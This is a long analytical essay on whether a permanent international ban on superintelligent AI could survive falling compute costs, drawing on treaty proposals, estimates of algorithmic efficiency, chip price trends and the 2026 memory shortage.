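# Would a permanent global ban on advanced AI last as computing gets cheaper?

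## What permanent relinquishment of advanced AI is, and what it would mean for it to be stable

Relinquishment of advanced AI is an enforced halt to the development of more capable artificial intelligence that its supporters intend to be permanent, or that has no end date or condition for ending it. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some proposals also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at those tasks. Supporters fear that humanity could not control such systems and might not survive them. Most proposals leave existing AI in use and ban only systems more capable than the best ones that exist when the halt begins.

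Some critics of such a ban fear that it would succeed and leave humanity in permanent stagnation, alive but without most of what advanced technology could bring. Others doubt that it could last, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and AI methods need less and less of it, so actors too small or too numerous to police could eventually build what the ban forbids. If the doubters are right, permanent stagnation is less of a worry, but the ban may collapse at a bad moment.

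### Relinquishment, conditional halts, pauses and slowdowns

In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for relinquishment. He says humanity should not train neural networks that outperform nearly everyone across a wide range of intellectual tasks: "Not now, perhaps not ever." His main proposal is an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one network, together with a limit on how fast the network may run. If some benefits turn out to need superhuman systems, he writes, people could still choose to develop such systems, carefully and as a species. But he sets no date or test for that choice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sorts possible agreements by their exit terms and cites Aguirre's position as the example of an agreement with no condition for relaxing it.

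A treaty of that kind could still end lawfully. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can dissolve any treaty by common consent, and a single state can, in narrow circumstances, invoke a fundamental change in the conditions that led it to sign. He thinks it would likely qualify as such a change if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. "Permanent" therefore describes what the signatories intend, and falling costs could bring about the change that allows them to leave.

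Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported in September on a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The law would bind only the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

A long halt with conditions for lifting it differs from permanent relinquishment, even if it might last for decades. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence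 until the danger has passed. One suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) has a years-long record of solving its problems. Others are an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project.

Whether a ban can end affects its members' incentives. A government that eventually wants superintelligence can stay in a conditional halt and work towards meeting the conditions. Under relinquishment, the same government must withdraw, cheat, or persuade the others to abandon the ban. Finke makes a related point about sovereignty, arguing that states prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out if their assessment of AI changes, and are more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too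 little of that freedom.

Other plans aim at delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. The scenario also sketches a "Plan S", which one participant in the discussion of the announcement described as an attempt to buy more than 25 years. An author conceded that Plan S might be even better than Plan A. Pauses can also be far shorter. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

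A slowdown lets AI capability keep rising, but more slowly. This is what the heads of leading AI companies mean when they call for the industry to "pace the frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it, not only on whether they do. He calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei wants rules that block models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and he delayed Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks.

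OpenAI's position is conditional, though it is easier to mistake for relinquishment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its future. The limits they propose would move as safeguards improve, and in the same essay they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

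As of early December 2026, no general halt is in force. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times) describes the agreement that several technology executives signed in September, when President Trump brought them together, as resting mainly on self-regulation. Companies have chosen every pause so far themselves. Calls for more are growing. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026). At a November summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much less, inviting states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk and saying that the aim was not to stop innovation (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

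### Training compute and why it gets cheaper

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. During training, a computer adjusts these settings over an enormous number of arithmetic steps as it processes data. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps is the system's training compute. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years.

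Regulators focus on training compute because they can count it. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, whereas the specialised chips that train large models are expensive and come from a supply chain that depends on very few firms at some stages. Regulators therefore use compute thresholds, which are limits in FLOP above which authorities monitor or forbid training. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute used to train GPT-4.

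Two trends determine what a given capability costs. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and it rises as people find better methods and better data. Put together:

cost of a capability = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

The top of the fraction shrinks while the bottom grows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen threefold each year. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same hardware performance fell about 30% each year. If both rates held for five years, the FLOP needed would fall by a factor of 243 and the price of each FLOP by a factor of about six, so a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost roughly $69,000 at the end. This is only an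 illustration, because both rates come from years when researchers and chipmakers were free to pursue these gains, and a ban would change that.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it measures progress from both more computation and better methods. Any fixed threshold on training compute limits only the first. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, and a developer can train a more capable model without crossing the legal threshold. For this reason, Finke says that a cap on training compute would not, by itself, pause AI development.

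People who propose caps recognize that the limits could erode. Aguirre concedes that as hardware got faster, his rule would cover ever smaller clusters of chips, perhaps even single processors. He adds that if the most capable systems followed the efficiency gains seen in image recognition, where the computation needed fell 2.5-fold a year, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long. Regulators might then have to judge systems by their risks or abilities, which are much harder to measure. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty gives the erosion of compute limits as the reason for restricting research as well as large training runs.

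### What would make a halt stable

A halt is stable if it is likely to persist because those able to break it are either unwilling to or are stopped before they succeed. Defection means developing AI that the halt forbids, whether secretly or openly. The breakout time runs from the decision to defect until the defector has the forbidden capability, and the response window is the part of that time in which others can still detect the attempt and act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a treaty that lets AI chips remain in existence might leave too short a breakout time. They estimate that if the world decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

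A halt to advanced AI can last because states don't want to build it or because others stop them. As an example of the first, Aguirre notes that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although doing so is probably feasible. He acknowledges that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly want, so his plan requires at least China and the United States each to decide, for its own reasons, against superintelligence. Verification then reassures each that the other has not changed its mind. Finke's assumptions are more pessimistic. If no state can remotely shut down another's chips, he expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

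An enforced halt, by contrast, restrains actors who would build the technology if they could. It lasts only while inspectors, export controls, sanctions or, at the extreme, military strikes stop those actors before they succeed. Any real ban would probably mix the two, with the major powers keeping it by choice and jointly imposing it on everyone else.

Some simple arithmetic shows how cheaper computing strains both supports. Let *n* be the number of actors able to defect, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the share of attempts that others stop in time. While these risks are small, the yearly chance that the halt breaks is about

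*n* × *p* × (1 − *s*)

If two states could build advanced AI, each had a 1% chance of defecting each year, and there were no enforcement, a halt would have about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years. With 200 such actors and enforcement that stopped nine in ten attempts, the chance would drop to about 2%. Enforcement would have to stop 99 in 100 attempts to bring it back to 67%. The calculation treats each decision as independent. This could overstate the halt's chances, since a rumour of one defection could set off others, or understate them, since a shared fear of superintelligence could restrain everyone at once. The inputs are invented, but in the real case too, if the number of capable actors grows, either their wish to defect must weaken or enforcement must improve for the halt to remain as likely to last.

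How long a halt must last matters as much as how many states are involved. The two-state halt with a 67% chance of lasting twenty years has only about a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. A conditional halt has to last only until a research problem is solved, but relinquishment has to last forever. Any constant yearly risk of collapse, however small, would eventually end it. For a ban to have a chance of being permanent, the yearly risk must keep shrinking, fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum. A ban could therefore be stable enough for MIRI's purposes and still be unstable as a permanent settlement.

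### The argument in five premises

The case that permanent relinquishment would fail, and that the failure would do harm, runs as follows.

1. The cost of reaching a given AI capability keeps falling, even under a ban.
2. Falling cost brings the forbidden capability within reach of more and more actors.
3. Enforcement cannot keep up with them for ever.
4. Sooner or later, therefore, someone defects or states withdraw, and the ban ends.
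5. Hardware and knowledge that accumulated unused in the meantime, known as an overhang, make the restart faster and more dangerous than uninterrupted development would have been.

Conclusion: permanent stagnation is less likely than its critics fear, and a dangerous restart is more likely.

Each premise can be disputed. The cost of forbidden AI would level off if a ban also curbed the sources of progress. MIRI's draft attempts this by restricting research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. On this view, historical rates of progress are a poor guide to the future because the industry that produced them would no longer exist.

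Someone could also argue that even if computation gets cheaper, superintelligence won't be within many actors' reach, because building it takes more than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. A small group with cheap hardware might lack both those people and the unpublished know-how. If the forbidden capability were far enough beyond what existed when the ban began, nobody would know which methods to make more efficient.

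A defender of the ban would say that enforcement need not fall behind, because it improves too. Regulators can lower a threshold as methods advance. Chips can carry locks that reveal where the chips are or disable them unless a licence is renewed. Aguirre places much of his hope in such locks.

Weak enforcement need not lead to collapse if the actors who could defect do not want to. If the world came to see superintelligence as suicidal, a ban would need little inspection, however cheap training runs became. A ban could also survive a breach, because other states might contain the defector and restore the rules. If one state withdrew, the remaining members might still be bound.

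Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still reject the one about the restart. Idle chips age and specialists retire. A halt could also leave behind things that make development safer, such as mature alignment research and institutions able to supervise a shared project. Producing these is the whole purpose of a conditional halt. If they outweighed the effect of the stored hardware and ideas, a ban would have been worth having even if it eventually failed.

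Some of the premises could be false even if the others are true. States can abandon a treaty because of a war or a change of government, so the ban might end even if the cost of AI never fell again. The two halves of the conclusion also need separate support, because one can show that a ban would be temporary without assuming anything about an overhang. A permanent ban would bring stagnation only if the forbidden systems were essential to most of what technology can offer. Aguirre denies that they are, and holds that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without superhuman general systems.

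## How fast the cost of reaching a given AI capability is falling

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may be referring to any of four costs. The first is the price of a FLOP, a single operation on bought or rented chips. The second is what providers charge per token, the fragment of text that language models read and write, for answers of a fixed quality. The third is the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. The fourth is what the leading companies spend on their newest system, the frontier model.

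Frontier models keep getting more expensive, while the other three costs have tended to fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Even if a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year, the training cost would nearly triple annually. Developers choose to spend more because larger runs produce better models.

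The cost that matters to someone planning to break a ban is the cost of training a model to a fixed capability somewhere above the frozen frontier. The rising price of frontier models does not protect the ban, because under a halt nobody is advancing the frontier and the defector has no newer rival to match. Cheap tokens mostly help people use models that the ban still allows. The price of a FLOP is one of the two factors that determine the training cost.

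Token prices can still serve as indirect evidence. *Price of Progress* (2025), quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the fall in prices among openly available models by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remainder, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. But a provider can also cut prices by accepting a lower margin or running the same model more efficiently, and neither makes training cheaper.

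### The cost formula

If both trends are steady, the cost of training to a fixed capability follows a simple rule:

cost after *t* years = starting cost ÷ (*h* × *a*)^*t*

Here *h* is the yearly gain in price-performance and *a* the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A value of 1 means no gain.

If *h* = 1.4 and *a* = 3, values used here only as an illustration, the cost falls 4.2-fold each year. It halves roughly every six months, and a training run that costs $1 billion today costs $1 million after about 4.8 years. The value for *h* matches an older finding by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the performance per dollar of the graphics processing units (GPUs) typically used in machine-learning research doubled every 2.07 years.

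Better algorithms account for about three-quarters of the fall in this example, measured on a log scale. The same thousandfold fall would take 6.3 years if only algorithms improved and more than 20 if only hardware did. An error in *a* therefore matters much more than an error in *h*, and *a* is much harder to measure.

The value of *a* also determines how quickly a fixed compute threshold, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, becomes less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With *a* = 3, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about fifteen months, unless the treaty's research restrictions slowed efficiency gains.

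### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, is the usual starting point. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The study used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted an equation in which a model's error depends on its size and the amount of training data, and in which the effective value of each grows by a constant factor every year. The study counts any improvement that size and data cannot explain as algorithmic progress.

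This method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is untrue. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Using updated data, the same essay gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 estimate.

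Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around another difficulty, which is that standard tests of AI, known as benchmarks, soon become too easy to track progress over many years. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they modelled capability as

capability = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) comes to about 6. So the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

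The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 50. Using Llama 2 alone gives a central value of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because Llama 3.1 has a smaller *k*, which means that more of the observed progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9.

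MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in training compute per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

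Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and acknowledges that these numbers are rough. It also offers a check that needs little statistics: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a well-known test of general knowledge, although both took about the same amount of compute to train. From the scores of GPT models, the essay derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

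The table applies the formula to each estimate, with *h* held at 1.4. The intervals are of different kinds, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What it measures | *a* (range) | Years for a $1 billion run to cost $1 million (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 4.8 (9.3–1.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models across 38 benchmarks | 6 (1–50) | 3.2 (20.5–1.6) |
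| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) | 2.6 (6.7–1.6) |
| MIRI | Expected rate of catching up | 20 (2–200) | 2.1 (6.7–1.2) |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 2024 figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, companies have made large gains in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning methods improved efficiency roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. Data that end in 2023 include none of these gains, and even the newer studies measure them poorly because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

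Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that estimates of how much algorithms have contributed also depend on the performance threshold researchers choose. Early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. But they might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

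For a ban, the biggest difference is between matching an existing model and surpassing it. A developer who wants to match one can train a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its original's capability with 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. Compute estimates usually leave out the larger model's training, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, but a search like MIRI's, for the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute, is likely to include some.

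Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let a developer reach a higher capability with the compute that trained the original model. MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold therefore mainly indicates how fast others could reproduce the most capable models that exist when a ban begins, which most proposed bans would leave in use. The frontier estimates of three- to sixfold are a better guide to the compute needed to go beyond those models, though they too describe capability levels that some developer had already reached.

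### Whether small actors benefit as much

All these averages could be misleading if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that they do. They trained small language models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed only about eightfold. With generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total reduction was still less than a hundredfold, compared with Ho's 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold for the same years.

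To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the change of design improved efficiency by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more in larger runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these changes account for 88% of the progress that they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

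For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from algorithms than small developers have. Small developers may also struggle to discover the methods that greatly improve huge runs, because those methods can show little benefit in small runs.

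Epoch AI objects that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about large runs require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested historical data for scale-dependent gains and found them negligible. The 2025 benchmark study had too little data to test for them. Data quality could also matter more than network design. Epoch notes in its essay that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

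*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another possible cause. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. If so, people limited to small runs might find methods suited to those, and past results would understate what they could achieve.

Prices help show what "small" means here. In September 2026, Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, rented for $3.28 an hour (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). If the chip runs at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a million dollars buys roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about forty times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate gains in the thousands. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would cost about two cents. Their result limits what a hobbyist could do, but a group with a few million dollars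 could use most of the methods that worked at the frontier in 2023.

Scale-dependence would make the cost fall more slowly over time for a defector with a fixed target. The target requires a large training run at first, but as the required compute shrinks, each new scale-dependent method saves a smaller multiple than it would have saved in a larger run. Suppose, again as an illustration, that *a* is 3 while the cost falls from $1 billion to $10 million, and 1.35 after that. The cost then takes about 6.8 years to reach $1 million, with more than half of that time spent on the last tenfold drop. If *a* stayed at 3, it would take about 4.8 years.

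Progress may also be less regular than the formula implies. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains, so large jumps could be rare, with long periods of minor refinement between them. Gundlach and colleagues add that measured progress depends on the baseline. In one example, the same series of models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM but no more efficient relative to a standard Transformer. A steep historical trend therefore does not guarantee further gains over today's methods.

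### Hardware prices and the shortage of 2026

The latest hardware figures are somewhat better than the illustrative 1.4. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing performance of AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

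Not every buyer gets that average. Google's and Amazon's own chips have very high performance per dollar in the data, but Epoch prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which an outsider could not match. Nvidia's H20, a chip made less powerful to comply with American export rules on China, delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The series also uses peak performance and the price of the chip without its server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) similarly leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

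Epoch's series ends in 2025, and prices rose in 2026. Between January and the autumn, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200, and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The figures come from the compute-trading platform Ornn via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that stands to gain from strong demand for AI.

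Other data also show rents rising, but not always by the same amount. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cited figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3 by August, a larger rise than in Ornn's data, while the B200's rose by less than a fifth. S&P Global Energy noted when it launched its own daily price assessments that rents are hard to compare because they vary with the provider and the contract.

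Buying chips also became more expensive. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

Memory chips were a large part of the cause. AI servers need a lot of DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor works on it. In January the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 55–60% in one quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

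DRAM prices do not look likely to fall soon. In November, TrendForce forecast that they would keep rising throughout 2027, but more slowly (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, the forecast rises would make DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of that year than at the beginning. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters.

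A shortage like this can stop the first premise from holding for a while. In the formula, rising prices push *h* below 1, and the cost of a capability then keeps falling only if algorithms improve faster than prices rise. If *a* = 3, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.3 over nine months. At Ornn's prices, reaching the same capability in October would therefore have cost about 40% less than in January on rented H100s, about the same on B200s, and about 14% more on H200s. If *a* = 6, the cost would have fallen on all three.

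The longer-term effect depends on whether prices jump once or stop falling. At the illustrative rates, a doubling in the price of a FLOP delays the fall in cost by about six months, after which it continues at the same rate as before. Only a lasting end to hardware gains would slow that rate. Demand for AI is causing this shortage, and greater efficiency may be increasing that demand, since cheaper computation makes more uses worth paying for. A ban on advanced AI could remove much of that demand.

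While it lasts, though, the shortage hurts small actors most. Large companies secure supplies through long-term contracts, and The New Indian Express notes that smaller firms have less bargaining power and may pay more. Renting old chips, normally a cheap way into AI, also became more expensive in 2026.

### How far the premise holds without a ban

There is strong evidence that the cost of reaching a capability some developer has already reached will keep falling, though the speed is very uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, the low end of both Epoch's and MIRI's ranges, and hardware stopped getting cheaper, the cost would still fall a thousandfold in ten years. On the most pessimistic reading of the benchmark data, algorithmic efficiency doesn't improve at all, and the same fall would take two decades through cheaper hardware alone.

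The formula needs a starting cost, which nobody knows for a capability that has not been reached. A bad guess need not change the forecast much. At the illustrative rates, each extra factor of a thousand in the starting cost adds only 4.8 years, so a system that would cost $1 trillion with today's methods would cost $1 million in under ten years. But that assumes today's methods could produce the system at some price. If superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet, it could not be built today at any price, and cheaper computation would not make it possible until someone had the idea.

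## Whether a ban would stop the cost from falling

Every rate of progress measured so far comes from years when companies were spending heavily on AI, reaching hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2026. A ban would remove much of the reason for that spending. It would probably slow progress in algorithms more than progress in chips, because people buy chips for many purposes that nobody proposes to ban, while research into stronger general models is mostly aimed at what a ban would forbid.

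### Chips without the AI boom

Gartner (2026) expects chipmakers to earn $1.6 trillion in 2026, with 36.5% of it coming from AI data centres. The remaining $1 trillion or so, from phones, computers, cars and everything else, is more than the $809 billion the whole industry earned in 2025, although the memory shortage has inflated the 2026 figure. Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook* puts the share from AI data centres higher, at up to about half. A ban on new training would not remove all of this demand, because data centres would still run the models the ban allowed. But Gartner expects AI data centres' share to reach 53% by 2030, so a later ban would cost the industry more.

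A ban would leave few chips unsold. According to DQIndia's *Delloite presents 2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, chips for generative AI bring in about half of the industry's revenue but make up roughly 0.2% of the units. The number of units matters because engineers find and fix the steps that ruin chips as output accumulates. A common model assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If that share is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and cumulative output doubles every two years, learning alone improves price-performance by about 12% a year. If yearly output stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A factory that has already made ten years' worth of chips at its current rate then gains about 2% a year over the next decade, and about 1% a year over the two decades after that.

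Ordinary chipmaking would keep most of its volume under a ban, and so most of the learning that comes from production. The steps that mainly serve AI, such as the advanced packaging that joins processors to fast memory, would lose far more of both. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Drives Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* describes chipmakers giving AI processors priority on their most advanced production lines, which may leave PC and phone chips on older processes for longer. A ban would free those lines, so some other products might improve faster. It could therefore first create a glut of hardware, making a FLOP cheaper for a while.

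GPUs also improved steadily before AI dominated the market. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a finding that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years over the preceding fifteen years, a 1.29-fold gain each year. For most of that time, gamers were bigger customers for GPUs than AI companies. A ban would mainly take away revenue for the next generation of factories. If it left the chip industry otherwise alone, a yearly gain in price-performance (*h*) between 1.1 and 1.3 seems plausible, compared with 1.4 in the boom years.

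Physics will eventually slow the gains with or without a ban. The same paper estimates the maximum efficiency of chips built with CMOS, the standard silicon technology. It takes the lowest plausible values for the energy used to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and for the energy lost to leaking current. From these it derives a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach that ceiling in the mid-2040s. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out reversible designs, which would recover energy that present chips lose as heat. Chips could still become cheaper to make even at the ceiling, but once efficiency stops improving, the price of electricity sets a minimum cost per FLOP.

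### Freezing or dismantling chip production

A ban could also target hardware directly. Besides restricting research into better AI chips, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap annual AI chip production at a level meant to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. They also discuss, but do not adopt, a stricter version that would end production. AI chips usually last only a few years in service, so the usable stock would then shrink and *h* would drop below 1.

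The concentration of the chip supply chain would make it easier for a ban to stop the cost from falling. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory AI chips need. They allow a decade or more for rebuilding a dismantled supply chain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and considers a method that needs no giant factory speculative and unlikely to arrive soon.

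The plants that make AI chips also make chips for phones and computers. Destroying them would set back ordinary computing, but keeping them would preserve the equipment and skills for making AI chips. Improvements in other processors could also lower the cost of training AI, because a good enough gaming card can do it. Scher and colleagues mention that regulators might have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Freezing *h* completely would therefore hold back a large part of computing. It would also change what a state gains by hiding chips.

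Like the shortage of 2026, a one-off cut in hardware would only delay the fall in cost, and the length of the delay would depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If dismantling hardware made a FLOP a hundred times more expensive and algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the efficiency gains would cancel the increase in about four years. If efficiency improved only 1.2-fold a year, that would take about 25 years.

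### How much research depends on experiments

Researchers find better algorithms by training models and comparing them, which uses a lot of compute. Modellers at the AI Futures Project estimate, from interviews and surveys, that ten times more compute for experiments yields about 2.5 times more research effort. Written as a formula, that is roughly

research effort ∝ (experiment compute)^0.4

Applied in reverse, the estimate implies that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would reduce research effort to 40% of its former level, and a hundredfold cut to 16%. If progress is proportional to effort and algorithmic efficiency would otherwise grow threefold a year (*a* = 3), then *a* falls to about 1.55 with the tenfold cut and 1.2 with the hundredfold cut. The modellers intended the estimate for moderate changes, so it is less reliable for deeper cuts.

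A ban could slow progress just by stopping the growth of compute and research staff, because past progress depended on that growth. The modellers estimate that experiment compute is currently growing about threefold a year and research staff about twofold. When they stopped compute growth in their model at the start of 2027, the arrival of an AI able to take over a company's coding slipped from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed the milestone by only about a year, because developers would by then have a much larger stock of chips. These forecasts come from one model with one person's settings, but they illustrate why a freeze on growth would slow progress much less if it came late.

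The evidence is mixed on whether researchers can make up for lost compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could compensate by hiring. In a second model, which accounts for useful experiments growing along with the leading systems, the two are complements, so hiring could not make up for a shortage of chips. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which model is right.

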